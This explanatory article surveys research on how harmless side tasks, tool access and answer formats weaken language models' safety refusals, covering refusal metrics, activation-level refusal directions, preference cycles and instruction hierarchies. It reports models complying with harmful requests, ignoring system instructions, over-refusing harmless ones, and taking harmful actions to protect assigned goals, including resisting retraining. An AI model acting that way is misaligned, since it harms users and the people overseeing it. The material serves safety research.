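# Goal-prioritisation conflicts in language models: how harmless side tasks can override safety refusals

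## What does it mean for a harmless side task to override a refusal?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models further trained to follow users' instructions and to refuse requests for harmful help. A message usually calls for only one of these behaviours, such as following a request for a soup recipe or refusing to help with a burglary. A goal-prioritisation conflict arises when one message calls for both.

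The side task can be quite ordinary. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) found in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* that models that read both images and text refused fewer harmful requests when they could also call simple tools, such as one that zooms in on a picture. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two fairly small models almost never refused hazardous multiple-choice questions, but refused some of the same questions when no answer options were given. The researchers did not disguise the requests in either experiment.

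### How one model learns both

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting it further on a smaller set of chosen examples and graded answers. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), they usually fine-tune for both instruction-following and safety, and the resulting model obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones. The same set of numerical weights produces both behaviours. A company may put separate filters around its model, but the refusals discussed here come from the model itself, which generates them word by word, as it does any other answer.

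The grading often uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a small model this way in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewarding safe final answers on harmful prompts and helpful answers on harmless ones. They included the harmless prompts to keep the model from collapsing into strict refusal. In such a scheme, each prompt is either harmful or harmless. Unless the developer also trains on harmful requests with a harmless task attached, how the model treats them depends on what it has generalised from the two kinds of prompt.

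OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used to teach refusal as an all-or-nothing choice. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, its models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. For GPT-5 the company switched to a method in which the reward for an answer is a product of two scores between 0 and 1:

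reward = helpfulness × safety

With made-up scores for helpfulness and safety, a fully helpful answer that clearly violates the safety policy earns 1 × 0 = 0. A refusal that offers good alternatives might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and a curt one 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The model can answer in full, give general guidance that stays within the policy, or decline and point the user elsewhere. Giving general guidance makes the conflict rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because some requests have no safe part to answer.

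### A surprise and a form

Suppose Dana is planning a surprise party for Maya on Saturday and tells a household assistant, which runs on a language model, not to reveal it. Maya asks the assistant what is happening on Saturday evening, and it replies that it can't discuss that. The next day she pastes in a weekly planner, asks the same question, and tells the assistant to put its answers in the planner and leave no field empty.

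No honest response gives Dana and Maya everything they asked for. If the assistant writes "party at Dana's", it completes the form but spoils the surprise. If it leaves the field blank, it keeps the secret but doesn't follow the instruction. It could invent a dentist's appointment, which would technically satisfy both demands, but the entry would be false.

Filling in the form is the side task, meaning a harmless instruction, format requirement or activity that accompanies a request. The secret stands in for the harmful information in a real case. If the assistant kept the secret when Maya simply asked, but writes it in the field when the question comes with a form, its behaviour shows a priority shift. This is a change in which objective governs the response while the request stays the same and legible, meaning that the model can still recognise it for what it is. "Priority" describes a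 pattern in the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that the model deliberates or wants to finish the form.

Developers expect a model's objectives to conflict at times. OpenAI writes that its objectives "can sometimes be in conflict" and instructs its models to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from the platform, the developer and the user. Anthropic's governing document for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), combines trade-offs, where enough gain on one objective outweighs a loss on another, with a few strict priorities, where no gain on a lower objective justifies any loss on a higher one.

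### Counting refusals

A refusal is a response that declines to give the harmful help requested. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical refusal into a stock statement of non-compliance and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. A program that searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" will miss a refusal that consists only of the rationale. It also won't detect harmful content that follows the apology. Arditi and colleagues counted such phrases, and they addressed the second problem by adding a separate score from a harmful-content classifier.

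Many unhelpful responses are not refusals in this sense. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety refusals from cases where the model lacks the ability to do what the user wants and cases where the request is too incomplete to answer. A model that garbles its answer, or misreads the question and answers a different one, has failed to help by accident. Counting that failure as a refusal would make the model look safer than it is.

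Partial answers are harder to classify. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted responses into refusals, partial answers with caveats, and compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, the shares over 876 harmful prompts were 83.1%, 10.9% and 5.9%. The failure rate is therefore about 17% if partial answers count as failures to refuse, and about 6% if they count as refusals. Researchers choose which rule to use, and their choice can change midway through a project. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the researchers rewrote the instructions for their first automated judge after finding that it labelled partial refusals as refusals.

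Once the rule is fixed, the refusal failure rate is simple:

refusal failure rate = harmful requests not refused ÷ all harmful requests

A model that fails to refuse at a higher rate is less safe. Takehi and colleagues measure this rate for the same models on the same requests, with and without tools, and the difference is the effect of adding the tools. If a model fails to refuse 20 of 100 requests on their own, and 27 of the same 100 with a form attached, the form has raised the rate by 7 percentage points.

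A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero on this rate, so the rate can't detect over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Kim and Kumar describe over-refusal as a frequent by-product of safety training, and Joad and colleagues measure it as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The two rates need separate sets of prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on questions from biological research, has 141 main prompts, many of which a scientist could have good reason to ask, and a separate set of 15 that any well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Without the separate set, an overly cautious model could have the same refusal rate as one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

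### Failures that look similar

Maya may learn about the party in other ways, and most of them have nothing to do with priorities.

She might disguise the question by asking for a poem whose lines spell out Saturday's plans, and the assistant may not recognise that writing it would reveal the secret. Yuan and colleagues say that refusal-centred training can fail in this way when users hide a harmful purpose in an innocent-looking query. This differs from a priority shift, which requires the request to be made openly.

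The assistant might also misunderstand. Perhaps Dana called the event "the thing at mine", and the assistant does not connect this with the planner entry "dinner, Dana's". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. That assistant pursues the wrong objective because it misread the task, and better comprehension would prevent the mistake.

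The assistant may instead have no rule that covers the case. Dana said not to tell Maya, but Maya's brother is asking, and nobody mentioned him. The counterpart in a real model is safety training that does not cover some kinds of input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards added after initial training may not generalise to all inputs, such as prompts in a language uncommon in the training data. This possibility is the hardest to exclude, because a model that fails to apply a rule can produce the same text as a model that has no rule for forms.

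Chance can also change whether a model refuses. A model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters. Larsen gave four downloadable models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) the same 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received at least one different label across these combinations. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, the labels for 5 to 12% of prompts changed between runs, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. These figures include moves from refusal to a partial answer, and requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than the rest. It is unclear how far the figures apply to the largest models. If Maya's assistant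 keeps the secret on Monday and reveals it on Tuesday, the form may not be the cause. Only a difference that persists over many requests and repeated runs is evidence that the side task had an effect.

### The diagnosis of 2023

The idea that safety training fails because a model has several objectives at once goes back to *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They examined GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and proposed two explanations for why the models gave harmful answers despite extensive safety training.

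One explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts make the first two goals conflict with the third. Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training objective. They say GPT-4 builds on the objective used for InstructGPT, which includes terms that keep the model close to its pretrained version and good at predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore competes with these terms even during safety training, and they conclude that making the model larger will not resolve the conflict.

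The other is mismatched generalisation, where safety training does not reach all the inputs that the model can handle. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its refusals don't extend to. For example, GPT-4 could follow instructions written in a certain text encoding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but it had fewer safeguards there than in plain English. Scale may make this problem worse, because safety training has to cover every new ability.

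Wei and colleagues list distracting extra instructions and unusual output formats under mismatched generalisation, as things that safety training had failed to cover, although side tasks would also fit naturally under competing objectives. On their reading, Maya's form works because nobody taught the assistant to keep secrets in forms, and the demand for completeness is irrelevant. A drop in refusals is not enough to establish which reading is correct.

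Developers have since replaced all three models and changed how they train refusal, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the models' internals, and acknowledged they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. The two terms remain in use as names for hypotheses, which later researchers could examine in open models.

### Refusal as a direction

Inside a model, text passes through a series of layers, or stages of computation. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position and one layer. In a real model the list has thousands of entries, and it can serve as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for a direction in this space that separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. They take the average activation of each group and subtract:

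r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

The result, r, is the refusal direction as Epifantsev and colleagues compute it. Arditi and colleagues instead subtract the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. This gives much the same direction if the model refuses nearly all harmful instructions and hardly any harmless ones.

Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Say that two refused prompts have the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two answered prompts have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so

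r = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3)

This arrow has length 5, and dividing it by its length gives (0.8, 0.6). The refusal score of an activation (a, b) is then 0.8a + 0.6b. The refused average scores 6.4 and the answered average scores 1.4.

Suppose a harmful request has the activation (5, 3), which scores 5.8, close to the refused group. Adding a side task changes the text, so the activation moves. If it moves to (2, 7), a distance of 5, the score stays at 5.8 because the movement is at right angles to r. If it moves to (2, 2), the distance is shorter but the score falls to 2.8, most of the way to the answered group.

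Arditi and colleagues tested whether this direction influences what the model does, or only separates the two groups, by changing the activations in 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the component along r was removed, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse more often on 100 harmless instructions. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, refused on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Activity along this direction therefore helps to cause refusal, at least in the models they tried. Later work questions whether one direction is enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of refusal directions that span up to five dimensions.

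Arditi and colleagues caution that the "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The distinction matters for side tasks because a low score could mean either that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it does but answers anyway. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing.

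## Do language models rank their objectives consistently?

A priority shift is easiest to recognise in a model that otherwise ranks its objectives consistently. If Maya's assistant puts secrecy above a complete form on every other occasion, the one time it writes "party at Dana's" in the planner stands out. The same entry from an assistant with no consistent ranking may not show that the form shifted its priorities. Before blaming a side task, it helps to know how consistently the model ranks its objectives without one.

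A language model's ranking of its objectives can go wrong in four ways. Its choices form a cycle if it puts A over B, B over C, and C over A. They reverse between contexts if it puts A over B in one situation and B over A in another. They reverse between ways of asking if the situation stays the same but the model chooses differently when the question changes, for example when the two options swap places. Finally, a model may disregard a stated ranking by following one instruction after being told that another comes first. A model can do this and still be consistent. If it always obeys the user over the developer, it has a clear ranking, even though the developer wanted a different one.

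### Why a cycle has no score

Each of the three responses to Maya's planner gives up one objective: secrecy if the assistant reveals the party, completeness if it leaves a blank, and honesty if it invents an appointment. Suppose Dana tests the assistant by offering it two of these responses at a time:

- Between revealing the party and leaving a blank, it leaves a blank, so secrecy beats completeness.
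- Between leaving a blank and inventing an appointment, it invents one, so completeness beats honesty.
- Between inventing an appointment and revealing the party, it reveals the party, so honesty beats secrecy.

Now try to give each objective a score u, with higher scores for more important objectives. The three choices require

u(secrecy) > u(completeness) > u(honesty) > u(secrecy)

The score for secrecy would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Each choice looks reasonable on its own, and Dana sees the problem only when she puts all three together. She also can't tell from these pairs what the assistant will do when all three responses are available.

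A reversal between contexts is less serious. Perhaps secrecy beats honesty while Maya is merely curious, but honesty beats secrecy once she is about to buy a train ticket out of town for Saturday. No single score covers both cases, but a score for each context does:

| Objective | Maya is curious | Maya is about to book a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3 | 2 |
| Honesty | 2 | 3 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 |

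The assistant is consistent within each column. However, if every message counts as its own context, some set of scores will always fit, and those scores can't be used to predict anything about the next message. Separate scores are informative only if someone decides in advance which messages share a context.

### The priority graph

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, represent a model's priorities as a graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. The points, or nodes, are instructions such as "answer in French" and values such as honesty. An arrow runs from A₁ to A₂ in a context C if the model favours A₁ when it has to decide between them:

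M(D, A₁, C) > M(D, A₂, C)

Here D is the model's decision, which follows a probability distribution that depends on the two options and the context. M measures how strongly that distribution favours an option, and the simplest choice for M is the option's probability. If the assistant leaves the planner field blank 70% of the time and reveals the party 30% of the time, the arrow runs from secrecy to completeness.

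A simple hierarchy is a chain of arrows. Tang and colleagues use the example of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which human safety comes before human orders, and orders before the robot's own survival. A cycle is a loop in the graph. In a reversal between contexts, an arrow points one way in one context's graph and the opposite way in another's.

Tang and colleagues define the graph and argue from it, but report no experiment. They argue that real models can have graphs with loops, that the arrows change with the user, the conversation so far and information from tools, and that someone could exploit this by inventing a context. They also leave M open, saying it could be anything from log-probabilities to a more complex score. The same model could therefore have two different graphs if one researcher computed M from the probability of the first word and another from a judge's rating of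 the whole answer. Another difficulty is that C covers everything surrounding the choice, so swapping the order of two options creates a new context just as raising the stakes does.

### How common are cycles?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) measured something close to such a graph. They used one-sentence descriptions of someone violating one of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. Seven principles give 21 pairs, and the researchers tested every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which made 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model and 60 sets in total. The models answered with a single digit, and the researchers recorded the probability of each digit.

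In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking fitted all 21 choices in the weak sense that the model chose the higher-ranked violation with at least 50% probability in every pair. Each of the other 24 sets contained at least one cycle. Only 8 sets met a 90% threshold. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the 50% threshold and 6 meeting the 90% threshold. All five models answered without reasoning first, so reasoning might make their rankings more consistent.

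Other researchers have found cycles to be much rarer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that between 95.7% and 100% of triples were free of cycles when models chose between investment portfolios. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used 500 descriptions of possible states of the world and found that larger models produce fewer cycles. When the question format stays the same, a model's choices can fall almost perfectly along one scale.

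The contrast is partly due to different ways of counting. Wasson and colleagues count a whole set as failing if any of its 35 triples of principles contains a cycle, whereas the portfolio figure is a share of individual triples. If each triple independently had a 98% chance of being free of cycles, a set of 35 triples would be free of them about half the time, since 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49. This is only a rough figure, because triples in the same set share pairs and so are not independent. But it shows that cycles can be rare among triples even when 40% of sets contain one. Portfolios may also be easier to rank, because return and risk are easier to put on one scale than disloyalty and unfairness.

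Some cycles could arise by chance, if a model has one ranking but applies it unreliably. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation with seven open models that compared the same items many times. If a model's choices come from one score per item plus independent noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. In a task about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

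Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices mix several rankings, each of which is consistent. Suppose a third of the answers follow the ranking A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three. A mixture of rankings generally predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. If this account is right, a side task might reduce refusals by making a different ranking more likely to govern the answer, without changing any of the rankings.

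Language models may not rank their objectives consistently. Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings could reproduce their models' probabilities in only 13 of 60 sets. Chawla and colleagues also found multiple rankings for plain facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among 50 American cities in some of its rankings and 41st in its most frequent one. Muddled knowledge can therefore make a model's choices look inconsistent even when its values don't conflict.

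### When only the question changes

The order of the options had a large effect on the moral choices. Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the options produced a different ranking or different cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one case, physical care fell from first to second-last in the ranking of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, although the descriptions had not changed. In the portfolio experiment, by contrast, most open models favoured the first option only when the two portfolios were identical, where the choice makes no difference.

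Averaging hides this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking with physical care first and loyalty last. For three of those four, that ranking did not appear in any individual set. In a made-up example, a model's choices in one set form a cycle, because it picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 40%. In another set, the figures are 60%, 40% and 80%, which give the order A, C, B. The averages are 75%, 65% and 60%, which give the order A, B, C, found in neither set.

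Results also depend on which answers a model may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models. They made one ranking from abstract questions and another from 3,000 concrete dilemmas, then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions with "depends" or "equal preference" and the researchers discarded those answers. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below, because too few firm choices remained.

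The models abstained on 48% to 100% of the abstract questions when allowed to. Much of the apparent ranking under forced choice may therefore exist only because the models could not answer "it depends".

Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) examined the same problem in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. According to Mahajan and colleagues' summary, models moved from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options. If so, a multiple-choice test would overstate how protective a model is when it writes freely. Epifantsev and colleagues found the reverse for hazardous questions, which models refused less often when they had to pick a letter. These findings don't contradict each other, because weighing two values is a different task from answering a dangerous question, but they give no reason to assume that one format is always safer.

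### When the situation changes

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the situation, giving ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scenarios in which two values conflicted. In one, a government proposed total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which set security against personal freedom. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value.

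When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice with high stakes, all ten models gave more weight to security and less to pleasure. Roles had an even broader effect. Models favoured security more than in their neutral answers when they argued as a security official, and less when they argued as a civil rights activist. This pattern held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. In a further test, two models that were told to treat one value as supreme ranked it first every time, even when they normally ranked it last.

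Context can change a model's priorities a great deal, but it doesn't change all of them equally. When the researchers invited criticism of a value, all ten models turned negative on six of the ten values, including tradition and achievement. None turned negative on self-direction or on universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

### Rankings that models ignore

A developer can write a system message, which sets up the assistant before the user's first message. Companies train models to follow rankings such as OpenAI's chain of command, which put the system message above the user's. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow this ranking, using pairs of harmless instructions that can't both be satisfied. The system message might ask for at least 300 words and the user for fewer than 50. The researchers combined six such pairs with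 100 writing tasks and put each instruction in the system message in turn, which gave 1,200 prompts. A program checked which instruction the answer followed.

The six models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B, are now old. They followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When two instructions conflicted, the average share of answers that satisfied only the system message's instruction ranged from 9.6% for Qwen 7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message usually raised this share, but to at most 63.8%, for GPT-4o. The models seldom mentioned the conflict.

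The content of an instruction often mattered more than its source. Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message, without any ranking, and measured the built-in preference as

bias = (R₁ − R₂) ÷ (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of answers that satisfy only one instruction or only the other. If 60% of answers are in lowercase and 20% in capitals, the bias towards lowercase is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. Many of the measured biases were larger than that. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving keywords out to putting them in. On length they differed, with Qwen 7B strongly favouring short answers and Llama 8B long ones. The pull of a side task may likewise depend on what it asks for, whatever its official rank.

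Geng and colleagues also tried social status in place of the system message. They put both instructions in one user message and attached each to a source, such as a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. For three models, they report how often the higher-ranked instruction won, among answers that satisfied exactly one of the two:

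| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often under every social framing than under the system message, and Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb such hierarchies from their training text. The figures give this limited support, because each instruction had the higher rank in half of the prompts, so a model that ignored rank would score about 50%. Qwen's 54.0% means that the executive's title made little difference, and Claude's 32.4% means that it usually followed the intern. Only the majority framing put all three models clearly above 50%. The layout may also partly explain the low scores for the system message,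 since the writing task was in the user's message, next to the competing instruction.

Some newer models do far better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations and found that overall compliance with the intended ranking varied from 32.9% to 97.8%. Average compliance was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system message, but 69.6% when text returned by a tool contradicted the user. The test is too different from the one in *Control Illusion* to compare the results directly.

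A model with a low score may still rank its objectives. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorted eight models into those that favour the system message, those that favour the user, and those unaffected by an instruction's position. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but its activations indicated which side it would follow, and changing them along a suitable direction raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The experiment covered only four conflicts between harmless instructions.

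Rankings of values are even harder to impose. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of 16 values into its system message, but this rarely brought its choices in the dilemmas closer to that ranking. Claude models' choices consistently moved further from it. Mahajan and colleagues report that a similar method used by Liu and colleagues improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. When Zhang and colleagues instructed models to put one value first, it worked every time, so models seem able to prioritise a single objective but much less able to keep a long list in order.

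### When a change of priority is right

Changing priorities is sometimes appropriate. A good doctor puts speed above a patient's comfort in an emergency and comfort above speed at a check-up. When interpreting their results, Wasson and colleagues leave open whether a ranking should vary with the severity of the violations, but say a decision-maker shouldn't reach a different conclusion because of which option came first.

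The difference is whether the thing that changed is a reason to decide differently. The stakes, the likelihood of harm and the authority of the person giving an instruction can be reasons, but the position of an option on the page can't. For example, "I told her because she was about to buy a ticket" explains why the assistant gave up Dana's secret, but "I told her because that option came second" doesn't.

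A test of whether models rank their objectives consistently has to vary the reasons for choosing each option as well as how the options are presented. A model that refused everything would give the same answer when the options were reordered, and only changing the stakes would show that its refusals didn't depend on them. By this standard, the role-playing in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is not inconsistent, because the prompt asked for it. Their pressure result is harder to judge, because the prompt raised the stakes, which can be a reason to favour security, but also forbade compromise. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

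Side tasks are harder to judge than swapped options because they add a reason to answer. Maya wants a complete planner, but that is a weak reason. Suppose keeping the secret scores 10 and answering Maya scores 6, so the assistant declines. If a complete planner adds 1, answering scores 7 and the assistant should still decline. Completing the planner would have to add more than 4 to justify a different response, unless the planner also contained new information, such as a note from Dana saying that Maya may now be told.

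A required format can sometimes add information of this kind to a harmful request. A multiple-choice question looks like part of an exam, and a single letter usually gives less practical help than a page of instructions, so a somewhat lower refusal rate might be reasonable. This reasoning does not apply when the side task only adds a little harmless work and the user still wants the same harmful detail.

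## Do models treat harm as a limit or as a cost to be weighed?

In the scores for Maya's planner, a large enough gain could outweigh keeping the secret. An assistant that weighs the secret this way can reveal it because a side task is important, while one that treats keeping the secret as a limit can reveal it only through some other failure, such as not noticing that the planner would give it away.

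### Strict priority and trade-offs

Give each possible response a score s for safety and a score g for everything else the user gains from it. Under strict priority, response 1 beats response 2 if

s₁ > s₂, or s₁ = s₂ and g₁ > g₂

Mathematicians call this order lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words the same way: the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A trade-off adds the two scores together, with a weight w on safety:

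V = w·s + g

If w is 10, losing 0.2 of safety costs 2 points, so any gain above 2 justifies it.

Strict priority becomes very demanding when harm is uncertain. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state it as a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. They show that no single utility score can represent such preferences, because with a single score any gain would outweigh a small enough chance of disaster.

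*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that won't drive to fetch a coffee if that would break a higher-priority rule against killing. But every car journey carries a tiny risk of killing someone, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would never drive if it could stay at home. A chatbot that followed such a rule would refuse most questions about chemistry. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, define a more practical version, in which a model must first reach a safety threshold and then be as helpful as possible. This is still a limit, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for falling below the threshold.

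### Why a weighted sum doesn't create a limit

A weighted sum can imitate strict priority if the safety weight times the smallest possible difference in safety exceeds the largest possible gain in the task score g. For example, if safety is either 0 or 1 and g always lies between 0 and 5, any safety weight above 5 is enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this idea to design an agent that accepts being shut down. The agent has four separate safety scores and a bounded task score, and the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh safety.

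Both conditions can fail. If safety comes in steps of 0.1, a weight of 10 makes one step worth only 1 point, so a gain of 2 outweighs it. If the steps can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough. Nayebi argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training models on people's judgements of answers, can't guarantee that safety will dominate because it merges all norms into one learned score.

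Developers also usually penalise a model for moving too far from a reference version of itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible result of such training. The probability of a response y is proportional to

P_ref(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β)

where P_ref is its probability under the reference model, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If r is a weighted sum, the log-odds of complying rather than refusing are

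reference log-odds + (gain in g − w × loss of safety) ÷ β

Each extra point of g therefore multiplies the odds of complying by the same factor, and every response the reference model might give keeps a nonzero probability. Real training doesn't reach this ideal. Adding a side task may not raise the reward, but if it does, the formula predicts fewer refusals.

Other reward schemes come closer to treating harm as a limit. OpenAI's scheme multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a severe violation gets zero reward however helpful it is. But Yuan and colleagues also give intermediate safety scores to borderline, low-severity violations. With made-up scores, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8 and beats a helpful refusal that gets 0.6. Severe harm can also be traded off when it is uncertain. A fully helpful answer with a 10% chance of being a severe violation gets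 0.9 on average, which also beats the refusal.

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a ceiling on average harm across all prompts. If a harmful answer scores 1 for harm, a safe one scores 0 and the ceiling is 0.1, a model can answer one prompt in ten harmfully and still comply. According to *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), the training maximises reward − λ·cost, where cost is the harm score, and adjusts λ as it goes, so the objective is again a weighted sum. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later variants that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

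Researchers can also train for strict priority directly. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) proved that their algorithms converge to behaviour that maximises one reward first, and a second only where this doesn't reduce the first. Huang and colleagues consider the classical procedure infeasible for language models, and approximate it by training on pairs of answers in which the safer one is always preferred and helpfulness only breaks ties. However, they weight each pair by the difference between the answers' total scores. If a safe answer scores 9 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and a harmful one scores 4 and 7, both total 11 and the pair has no influence on training. Some of the pairs in which safety and helpfulness conflict most could therefore have the least influence.

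### Fourteen goals and eighteen harms

A trained model may not behave as its reward would suggest, so answering the question requires an experiment. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, ran one on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They assigned the model a goal and told it that a harmful action was the only way to achieve it, so refusing meant giving up the goal.

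Twelve of the 14 goals belong to four families, each with three levels of importance. They range from avoiding ten minutes offline, or finishing a routine weekly report, to preventing a hundred deaths. The other two, taken from earlier safety tests, are to serve American interests and to protect the model's own harmlessness from retraining. The 18 harms fall into six categories, including deception, coercion and sabotage, each with three levels of severity. One of the mildest is to delay non-urgent help by ten minutes, and one of the worst is to cancel an emergency dispatch and leave a person to die. Pairing each goal with each harm gave 14 × 18 = 252 conflicts.

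The model answered with a single letter, A or B. Before choosing a letter, a model computes a raw score for each, and Jaipersaud and Creager recorded the score for the harmful option minus the score for refusing. They averaged this margin over five wordings and both orders of the options. The logistic function converts a margin m into a probability:

P(harmful option) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A margin of 0 means 50%, and negative margins favour refusal.

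To find out whether importance and severity explained the margins, they first had to measure both. They asked the model which of two lost goals would be worse, and in a separate set of questions which of two harmful actions would be worse. A Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into a scale, much as chess ratings summarise who beats whom. It gives each item a score u, chosen so that

P(i is worse than j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

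comes as close as possible to the observed answers. If losing one goal scores 2 and losing another scores 0.5, the model should call the loss of the higher-scoring goal worse 82% of the time.

Qwen favoured the item with the higher score in 99% of the goal pairs on one scale and 98% of the harm pairs on another. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers left out a wording or reversed the options. In this format, Qwen was much more consistent than the models that Wasson and colleagues asked about moral violations. The task was also easier, because items such as a late report and a hundred deaths are easy to rank.

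Jaipersaud and Creager then predicted the margins with a simple sum:

margin = a + b·(goal importance) − c·(harm severity)

They estimated a, b and c from some of the conflicts and tested the formula on the others. The held-out R² is the share of the variation in those other margins that the formula explains:

| What the formula includes | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | .234 |
| Harm severity only | .302 |
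| Both | .558 |
| Both, plus an adjustment for each category of harm | .590 |
| Both, plus an interaction between them | .592 |
| A separate effect for every goal and every harm | .810 |

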